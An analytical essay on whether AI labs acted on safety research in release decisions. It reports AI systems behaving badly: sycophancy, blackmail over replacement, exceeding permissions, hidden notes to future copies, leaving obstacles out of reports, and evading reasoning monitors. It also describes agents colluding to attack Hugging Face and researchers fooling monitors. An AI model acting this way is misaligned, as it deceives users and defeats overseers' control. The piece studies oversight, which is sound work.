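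METR asked for further checks on this test. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI fixed the problems and tested all the models again. It also added a new test of similar skills, based on procedures that were not available online, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers during training. The company replaced an outdated virology test with the current version and explained how it had calculated the experts' scores. It stated more clearly what money, data and expertise it assumed an attacker would have. It also reported separately the questions a model refused to answer and those it could not answer.

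These changes are good evidence of instrumental use. The advice came first, each change corresponds to a particular item, and METR and OpenAI agree on five of METR's six urgent items. It is less certain what OpenAI would have done without the advice. OpenAI might have added extra training aimed at the skill that ProtocolQA measures even if METR had not recommended it. Both organisations list this recommendation as adopted, but Wallace and colleagues attribute the training to their own first experiments, which had shown that models fell furthest short of experts on this skill.

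### The criteria for "High"

The three urgent recommendations that OpenAI says it rejected were all about how to measure danger. The first was to give the model better supporting software in every test. OpenAI answered that it had done this in some tests and expected little further gain. The second was to compare open and closed models while accounting for the questions closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that the comparison would not reveal much, because closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions used in most of its tests. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it considered it a unique signal, and added that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

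The disagreement over ProtocolQA is difficult to judge without knowing OpenAI's criteria for classifying a model as High. Keeping the test may have been the cautious choice, since it covered a skill that the others missed. But if a model has to outscore experts on every test to be classified as High, each additional test makes that classification less likely. ProtocolQA could have been the main reason o3 was not classified as High, although o3 also scored below the experts on the new test.

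In one of its urgent requests, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, and for its reasons for choosing those criteria and for including ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA adds, but it did not publish the criteria and described the classification as "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

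The model card lists "preparedness criteria" among the recommendations OpenAI implemented. The card gives some indicative figures, such as the expert score a model would have to reach on the new test, but it does not show how the scores combine into a classification, so METR counted the request as only partly addressed.

This was probably the most important item on METR's list. If OpenAI had published a threshold in advance, outsiders could have seen which result would have obliged the company to treat the model as dangerous. Without one, they can't tell whether the model met a standard set beforehand or OpenAI judged it acceptable after seeing the results. But a rigid rule would give the wrong answer when a test is flawed, as ProtocolQA turned out to be. METR acknowledged that fixed thresholds are also hard to maintain when a lab adds new tests. It suggested that companies could update their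 thresholds regularly, provided they showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing began.

### The nondisclosure agreement

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI required one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing the criteria for High. OpenAI considers the content of unreleased drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the passage.

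METR disclosed the edit, so readers know that something is missing. But comparing drafts is one of the best ways to tell whether advice changed a document, and the missing comparison concerned the one urgent item on which METR and OpenAI disagree.

OpenAI seems to require this kind of approval routinely. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and treat the assessors' own work and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some protection is reasonable when reviewers see details that could help an attacker or a competitor, but a company could also use the right of approval to keep embarrassing findings private. METR has since obtained better terms for at least one publication, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the companies it covered had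 no right to approve.

### The decision to release

After the experiments, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained copies of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The group, like the researchers, had received METR's recommendations. In its account, METR takes no position on whether the group was right.

OpenAI was already planning the release during testing. It writes in the model card that, "given our plan to release gpt-oss as open weights", it also asked whether the model would make open models in general much more dangerous in biology. SecureBio, here in a second role as a tester, found that the copy trained for biology generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available to it at the time, but worse than o3. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out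 before OpenAI had finished testing. OpenAI judged them competitive with its own model, so it concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do.

Wallace and colleagues note that they did not give the rival models any special training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of companies could each add a little until open models became dangerous, without any single release appearing to matter.

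The paper says that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". That may well be true, but the results supported the existing plan, so they can't show whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release over worse findings. If it would have, the reviewers made an important decision somewhat better informed. Either way, their documented influence is on the method, where OpenAI used their advice instrumentally. The reviewers were not asked whether to release the model, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes any recommendation that changed the release. Weiss would have expected this of a commissioned study.

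### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In late October 2025, METR completed a review for Anthropic, which did ask for its opinion on the main conclusion. Anthropic had written a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its models might take harmful actions of their own accord that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the work began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a full draft along with the parts it proposed to redact.

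METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the models. One was that training had not penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. This mattered because the draft relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. A model that has learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning may look safe to anyone who reads that reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

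Few cases offer such direct evidence of uptake. Anthropic first answered with what it believed, then corrected itself after METR pressed the point and it checked. The company might have found the mistake later by itself, but it had already given the wrong answer when asked directly. Other parts of the report also improved. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

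METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, though it thought some of the arguments were overconfident. For example, it thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing anything about them. The nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, and the company made no changes. To verify what Anthropic told it, METR had planned to interview several employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication.

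No release decision was at stake in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), because both models were already in use. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for assessments that its frontier safety policy might later require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues say that they substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen, and that the work supported changes to training meant to keep the models' reasoning honest and readable. They credit the drafting process and two sets of reviewers, METR and an internal team, so METR's share in these changes is unclear. They also say that they don't endorse every concern the reviewers raised.

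The changes to training did not fully solve the problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists later errors of the same general kind ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). In the most recent, Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the scoring system used in training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Correcting a report took weeks, but preventing the error would have required reliable checks in every training run. Outside review continued, and METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6.

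### OpenAI's decision not to train on written reasoning

OpenAI says in the gpt-oss-120b model card that it decided not to put any "direct optimization pressure" on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), meaning that training did not reward or penalise its content. The company links this choice to its own research and to a position paper it had recently joined.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. When a task is hard enough, today's models have to write out intermediate steps because they use the text as working memory. An automated monitor can read those steps and flag signs of bad intent. If developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may stop revealing what drives the models' behaviour. The paper recommends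 that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

This paper probably did not prompt OpenAI's decision, because it appeared in July 2025, only weeks before the release, and OpenAI must have chosen its training method earlier. The decision also doesn't exactly match the paper's position. Korbak and colleagues did not call for a ban on training the reasoning. They thought some forms of it might make models safer, and they warned that firm commitments to preserve the current situation could hinder better methods.

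The people giving and receiving the advice also overlapped. Six of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and the gpt-oss model card lists four of them as contributors, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. The authors wrote as individuals, though OpenAI says "we joined" the paper. The six may have been recommending to other labs what they already did at OpenAI.

OpenAI's earlier experiments are a more likely cause. They had shown that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and continue to misbehave. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026; "RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward), OpenAI writes that it has maintained a policy against grading written reasoning "as a result" of that research. This is OpenAI's own explanation, but it links a specific finding to a specific rule. OpenAI kept the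 policy even after a new automated check revealed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It published the error and reported no clear loss in how well it could monitor the models.

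## Three release decisions: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra

The reviewers of OpenAI's open-weight model had no say in its release. In three other cases, researchers had findings that counted directly against a planned release. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its own testers, and withdrew it within days. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

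### What OpenAI's testers noticed in GPT-4o

GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week after the update launched, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained with unusual frankness how it had passed review.

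Part of the cause was in training. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

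OpenAI then ran automated tests on the finished model using fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. The only warning came from in-house experts who talk to each new model before launch, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

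No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI does not name who made the decision.

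The testers' finding failed one of Weiss's conditions, that results should be unambiguous and well supported. A manager can't tell from a report that a model feels off what to repair or how much harm to expect. The A/B test gave clear numbers, but they were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and also counted thumbs-up ratings in the trial. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, so a good result could not rule out sycophancy and might even have resulted from it. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing sycophancy because they judged the model against the Model Spec as well as their own taste.

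### The rollback and the new launch rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw a clear problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

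The old version was still available, so OpenAI could correct the mistake with fairly little effort. That may have made it easier to launch despite the doubts. The company had also expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, which suggests that nobody saw the launch as an important decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating deception, hallucination (making things up), reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track overall progress than to stop a release. It also promised to act on imperfect measurements or qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good. Other changes included adding sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, an early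 testing phase for volunteers.

The testers' warning had no effect on the launch. It reached "effort" on the ladder of research use, because OpenAI considered it but relied on the other evidence. The warning probably did influence the new rules. Without the testers, OpenAI would still have had to withdraw the update and would presumably have added a sycophancy test, but it would have had less reason to promise that experts' impressions could outweigh favourable numbers. That promise responds directly to what had gone wrong, though its value depends on whether managers keep it when the next popular model feels slightly off to testers.

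### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, taken before training was complete. It wanted an outside check in case its own assessment had blind spots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions.

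Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and many of its tests put the model in extreme situations. It still advised against deploying the snapshot, either inside the company or to the public, because the snapshot "schemes and deceives at such high rates."

Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour in the snapshot. They linked it to the snapshot's excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions in system prompts. This could explain much of Apollo's result, because tests for scheming often use the system prompt to give the model a goal and tell it to pursue that goal single-mindedly. A model that obeys system prompts too readily may go to extremes without having any aims of its own. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this kind of obedience. It trained the model further and judged that the final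 version behaved roughly like other deployed models in such situations.

Apollo had found the fault but did not test the final version, so Anthropic had no independent evidence that it had fixed the problem. It relied on its own sabotage tests and its staff's experience with the model. Anthropic had reason to be confident, since it had found a plausible cause and the later tests showed improvement. But it had hired Apollo because its own tests might miss something, and they might also miss problems with the repair. Repeating Apollo's tests would also have shown whether the system-prompt problem had caused the deception.

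Anthropic's tests of the released model still found concerning behavior. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

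It is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed Anthropic's plans. Anthropic did not release the snapshot, which matched the advice, but companies normally train a model further after an early snapshot. Anthropic's staff also already knew about the fault, like the engineers in the invented case who find the broken filter before the outside evaluators report it. Apollo's report may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough, but the system card doesn't identify any change that Anthropic made only because of Apollo.

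There was also no rule for what should follow from such a finding. Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had thresholds for help with weapons and for automated AI research, but none for a model's tendency to deceive. Managers were free to decide how much weight to give Apollo's advice and whether to ask for a second test.

The advice is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Fortune (2025), in reporting Apollo's warning, noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing model cards. Other labs may have ignored similar advice without publishing it.

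### The biological-risk trials and Anthropic's stricter safeguards

The Responsible Scaling Policy had a much clearer effect on the same release. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires the third level, ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic can't rule out that a model has reached this threshold, it must still apply ASL-3 safeguards.

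In one test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Experts gave the control group's plans an average score of 25%. The average was 42% for people who used Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who used Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times the control group's score. The trial did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans. But because of the result, Anthropic could not rule out the danger for Opus 4, which it had done for earlier models.

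Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2. It described the ASL-3 safeguards as precautionary and provisional because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The new safeguards included automated filters that monitor conversations and block help with weapons, and tighter security to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

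This is good evidence of instrumental use. The two models came from the same company on the same day and went through the same kind of assessment, but their results and safeguards differed. A general desire to appear careful would not explain the difference. Cost might explain some of it, since people tend to use the smaller model for cheaper, high-volume work, where extra filtering is more burdensome.

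By the time of the trial's finding, Anthropic had already said, in February 2025, that its next model might well need ASL-3, and it had been preparing the safeguards. The finding therefore fitted into an existing procedure, much as the reworded letters did in the US cities. Acting on it also cost far less than cancelling the model would have. The filters covered a narrow range of subjects, most customers would never notice them, and Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.

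About a week before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special access who tries to steal the weights. Anthropic may have had good practical reasons, since defending against one's own staff is very difficult. But because it could narrow the requirement shortly before it took effect, the policy constrained the company less than one fully fixed in advance would have.

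### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them.

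The release had considerable commercial value. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful when it meets an obstacle, but it is a fault when the obstacle is a missing permission. OpenAI could not separate this fault from the model's main selling point as easily as Anthropic could put a filter around Opus 4's knowledge of biology and leave the rest of the product alone.

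The company was also under pressure from competitors and investors. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings.

It is unclear who made the final decision on GPT-6.1. Jain announced it and runs the safety systems team, but may not have had the authority to make it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and since September 2024 a board committee has had the power to delay a launch. NPR attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, which suggests that in-house research reached whoever had the authority.

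Before GPT-6.1 failed, OpenAI had already set several standards that the model might have missed. After the sycophancy episode, it had promised that deception could block a launch. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. Certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI restarted a large one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. By 3 September, it had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, well before the question of a public release came up. "The bar" in Jain's statement could refer to any of these standards or to a broader judgement.

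OpenAI proposed moving the decision earlier still. On the day the news broke, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The ideal is a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines. Finding a serious fault during training gives a company more time to act and puts less money at stake than finding it weeks before launch, when the company has already paid for the training and announced or planned the product.

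The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 shows strong signs of uptake. OpenAI had planned a release, the findings counted against it, and the company cancelled it at some loss to itself, giving the findings as its reason. But OpenAI has not published a detailed record of the tests, as it did for its open-weight model, so outsiders can't judge how bad the results were or whether it had other reasons to drop the model, such as disappointing performance.

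### What was different about GPT-6.2 Astra

News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 or delayed it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the model's successor on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Customers who had expected a new Astra model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. The delay was a real setback in a market where OpenAI had released several models in September alone, but a much smaller one than losing a product.

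*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card's main findings. On most alignment tests, the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, a mild form of deception. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

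These highlights compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version that OpenAI shelved. OpenAI's bar may have been roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra, so that GPT-6.1 fell below it and GPT-6.2 came close enough. If so, the bar prevents large steps backwards but does not require progress. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, argues that even a constant score means losing ground, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and the problems the models pose become harder. The card itself gives some support to his point about misleading tests. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, its score will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere, so a constant score may conceal worse behaviour.

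OpenAI also strengthened the controls around the model, applying what it called its strongest safeguards yet and tightening internal security against misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models. It rated both GPT-6.2 models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. A day after the system card, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a series of defences: isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and adding protections against misuse and misalignment for public release. In it, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

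So OpenAI may have approved GPT-6.2 because the model behaved better than GPT-6.1, because the safeguards were stronger, or both. If the alignment findings led OpenAI to retrain the model until it was more honest, they did much more than delay the release. If OpenAI mainly added more monitoring to a similar model, the findings changed how it managed the risk, and the model's growing ability to evade monitors becomes a more serious problem.

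### Who could stop the release, and on what grounds

The table treats the two Claude Opus 4 findings separately, because Anthropic handled them so differently.

| | Who could stop the release | When the finding came | Rule in advance | What stood against acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, testers' doubts | OpenAI; no individual named | After training, before launch | None for sycophancy | Good automated tests; users liked the update | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
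| Claude Opus 4, Apollo's advice | Anthropic's leadership | During development | None for deception | A major launch; signs that further training had worked | Further training, no retest by Apollo, launch |
| Claude Opus 4, biological trials | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Before launch, with safeguards in preparation | ASL-3 if Anthropic could not rule out the danger | Cost of filters and security | Launch with stricter safeguards |
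| GPT-6.1 Astra, alignment tests | OpenAI's leadership or a board committee | By late September, for an October launch | Deception could block a launch; exact threshold unclear | Expected gains in independent work; rivals; planned stock listing | No launch; successor in November |

The labs changed their plans in the two cases where a specific rule applied and went ahead with the launch in the other two. Four findings at two companies can't establish that the rules caused this difference. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o were the vaguest of the four findings and would have been the easiest to dismiss under any rule. Apollo's advice is the better comparison because it was explicit and serious. Even so, further training was a possible remedy for Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had little time to retrain GPT-6.1 before October.

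A rule may matter mostly because it changes who has to persuade whom. OpenAI's testers had to persuade somebody that their impressions outweighed a trial's encouraging results. Under Anthropic's policy on weapons, uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards, so anyone who wanted to launch without them had to show that there was no danger.

### Lawsuits and publicity as a rival explanation

Labs might act mainly because they fear lawsuits and bad press, and use research only as a respectable reason. This is at least partly true of OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts. Over the following weekend, it got evidence from real use, while people shared examples of the model's flattery online. Those two days of user reactions led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

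Lawsuits are a less likely cause. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, filed the best-known case over GPT-4o in late August 2025. By then, almost four months had passed since OpenAI withdrew the update and announced new rules under which personality and deception could block a launch. The company could have foreseen legal trouble, and it acknowledged in May that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

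Publicity explains even less about Claude Opus 4. Apollo's warning and the results of the biological trial became public when the model was released, so no outcry over them could have shaped the release. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, which gives it a reason to adopt and publicize safeguards. But that reason applied equally to Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stricter safeguards.

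Of the three decisions, the one on GPT-6.1 is the hardest to separate from outside pressure. The July incident had drawn attention to OpenAI's safety practices, and NPR described a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. The planned stock listing could have encouraged or discouraged a release, since investors want new products but a dangerous failure just before it would be very expensive.

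But the findings about GPT-6.1 are a better explanation for why OpenAI stopped it than fear of publicity alone. OpenAI faced much the same pressure when it released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before the news about GPT-6.1. Outside pressure may still have affected how strict the tests were. OpenAI raised its alignment thresholds after the July incident, so a model with GPT-6.1's results might have passed in June.

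## METR's work at OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

METR examined OpenAI's internal models a few months before the July 2026 incident that made the company raise its alignment thresholds, and it returned afterwards to investigate the incident. Its earlier work was a general warning, and no particular decision depended on it. The investigation concerned a failure that had already happened, which OpenAI had publicly promised to explain.

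### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the report covers mid-February to mid-March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to assess each company as a whole, including models it might use internally for months or never release, rather than test one model at its release. It also wanted to repeat the exercise periodically.

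METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could comment on a draft a week before publication, but unlike OpenAI in the 2025 gpt-oss review, they had no right to approve the text. METR therefore controlled its conclusions, but not all the evidence it could publish to support them. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant.

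A company could also withdraw before approving its material without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether others joined and dropped out. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced this design and some smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were not central to the assessment and that it could not firmly defend, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator depends more on this relationship than the company does on being evaluated.

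In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. The companies' monitoring had caught many such cases, but its quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered his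 or her notes and brainstorming, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

The *Progress Report* covers March to June and lists no changes that companies made because of these findings. Companies may have acted on their private reports without saying so. But OpenAI's monitoring still had at least one important gap by July. The company monitored models' written reasoning in many of its large training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the hacking tests that led to the attack.

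The Frontier Risk Report met few of Weiss's conditions for direct use. METR's summary makes recommendations for future assessments, such as conducting them regularly and setting clearer standards for disclosure. None of them specifies which safeguard a company should add or which test it should stop. A report like this could still have changed how people at OpenAI interpreted what they saw next.

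### The signs OpenAI missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

Agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, a week before METR published its warning. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account does not indicate that anyone connected this with METR's report, although METR had just described the danger of agents operating without people's knowledge.

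A second sign came a month later. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 10 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice it until an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

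The best chance to prevent the attack was the response that began on 5 July, when OpenAI had interrupted the tests and had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. Two groups of staff had already seen agents using a message board, but OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response. For these leaders, the late-May observation had not reached transmission, the first stage of Landry's ladder.

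OpenAI's explanation, which is plausible, is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. To a security team, the events of early July would have looked like a break-in, and the natural response was to repair the service. Someone who studies how models behave might have asked why agents with separate tasks were cooperating, and whether they would do it again on the repaired service. OpenAI did not have clear enough rules about who had to be told of such behaviour or who could stop a test because of it.

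This was a failure to use in-house research, which helps explain why METR's May report had little effect. If a specific observation from OpenAI's own staff did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests, a general warning from outside was unlikely to change their decision.

### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but had not said when it would appear. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and on 29 July it reached an agreement with OpenAI.

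METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

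They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI added the last question, which could have shifted some of the blame onto the test but was reasonable to ask. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones that none of its models had ever solved, and some were probably impossible.

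METR's proposal provides a standard for judging this access. The table compares what the investigators got with what METR had asked for, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents; not the internal model behind the rest, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers |
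| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 80 at first and about 1,300 by the third visit, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope, along with how the behaviour arose in training |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with further analysis and writing elsewhere |

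METR had said that a narrower first investigation could be worthwhile because it would establish basic facts sooner, and OpenAI agreed to one. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The signs that staff had seen in May were out of scope, and so was the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation.

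The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. Instances of this model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, though they saw no specific case of this. The investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

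### What OpenAI learned from the drafts

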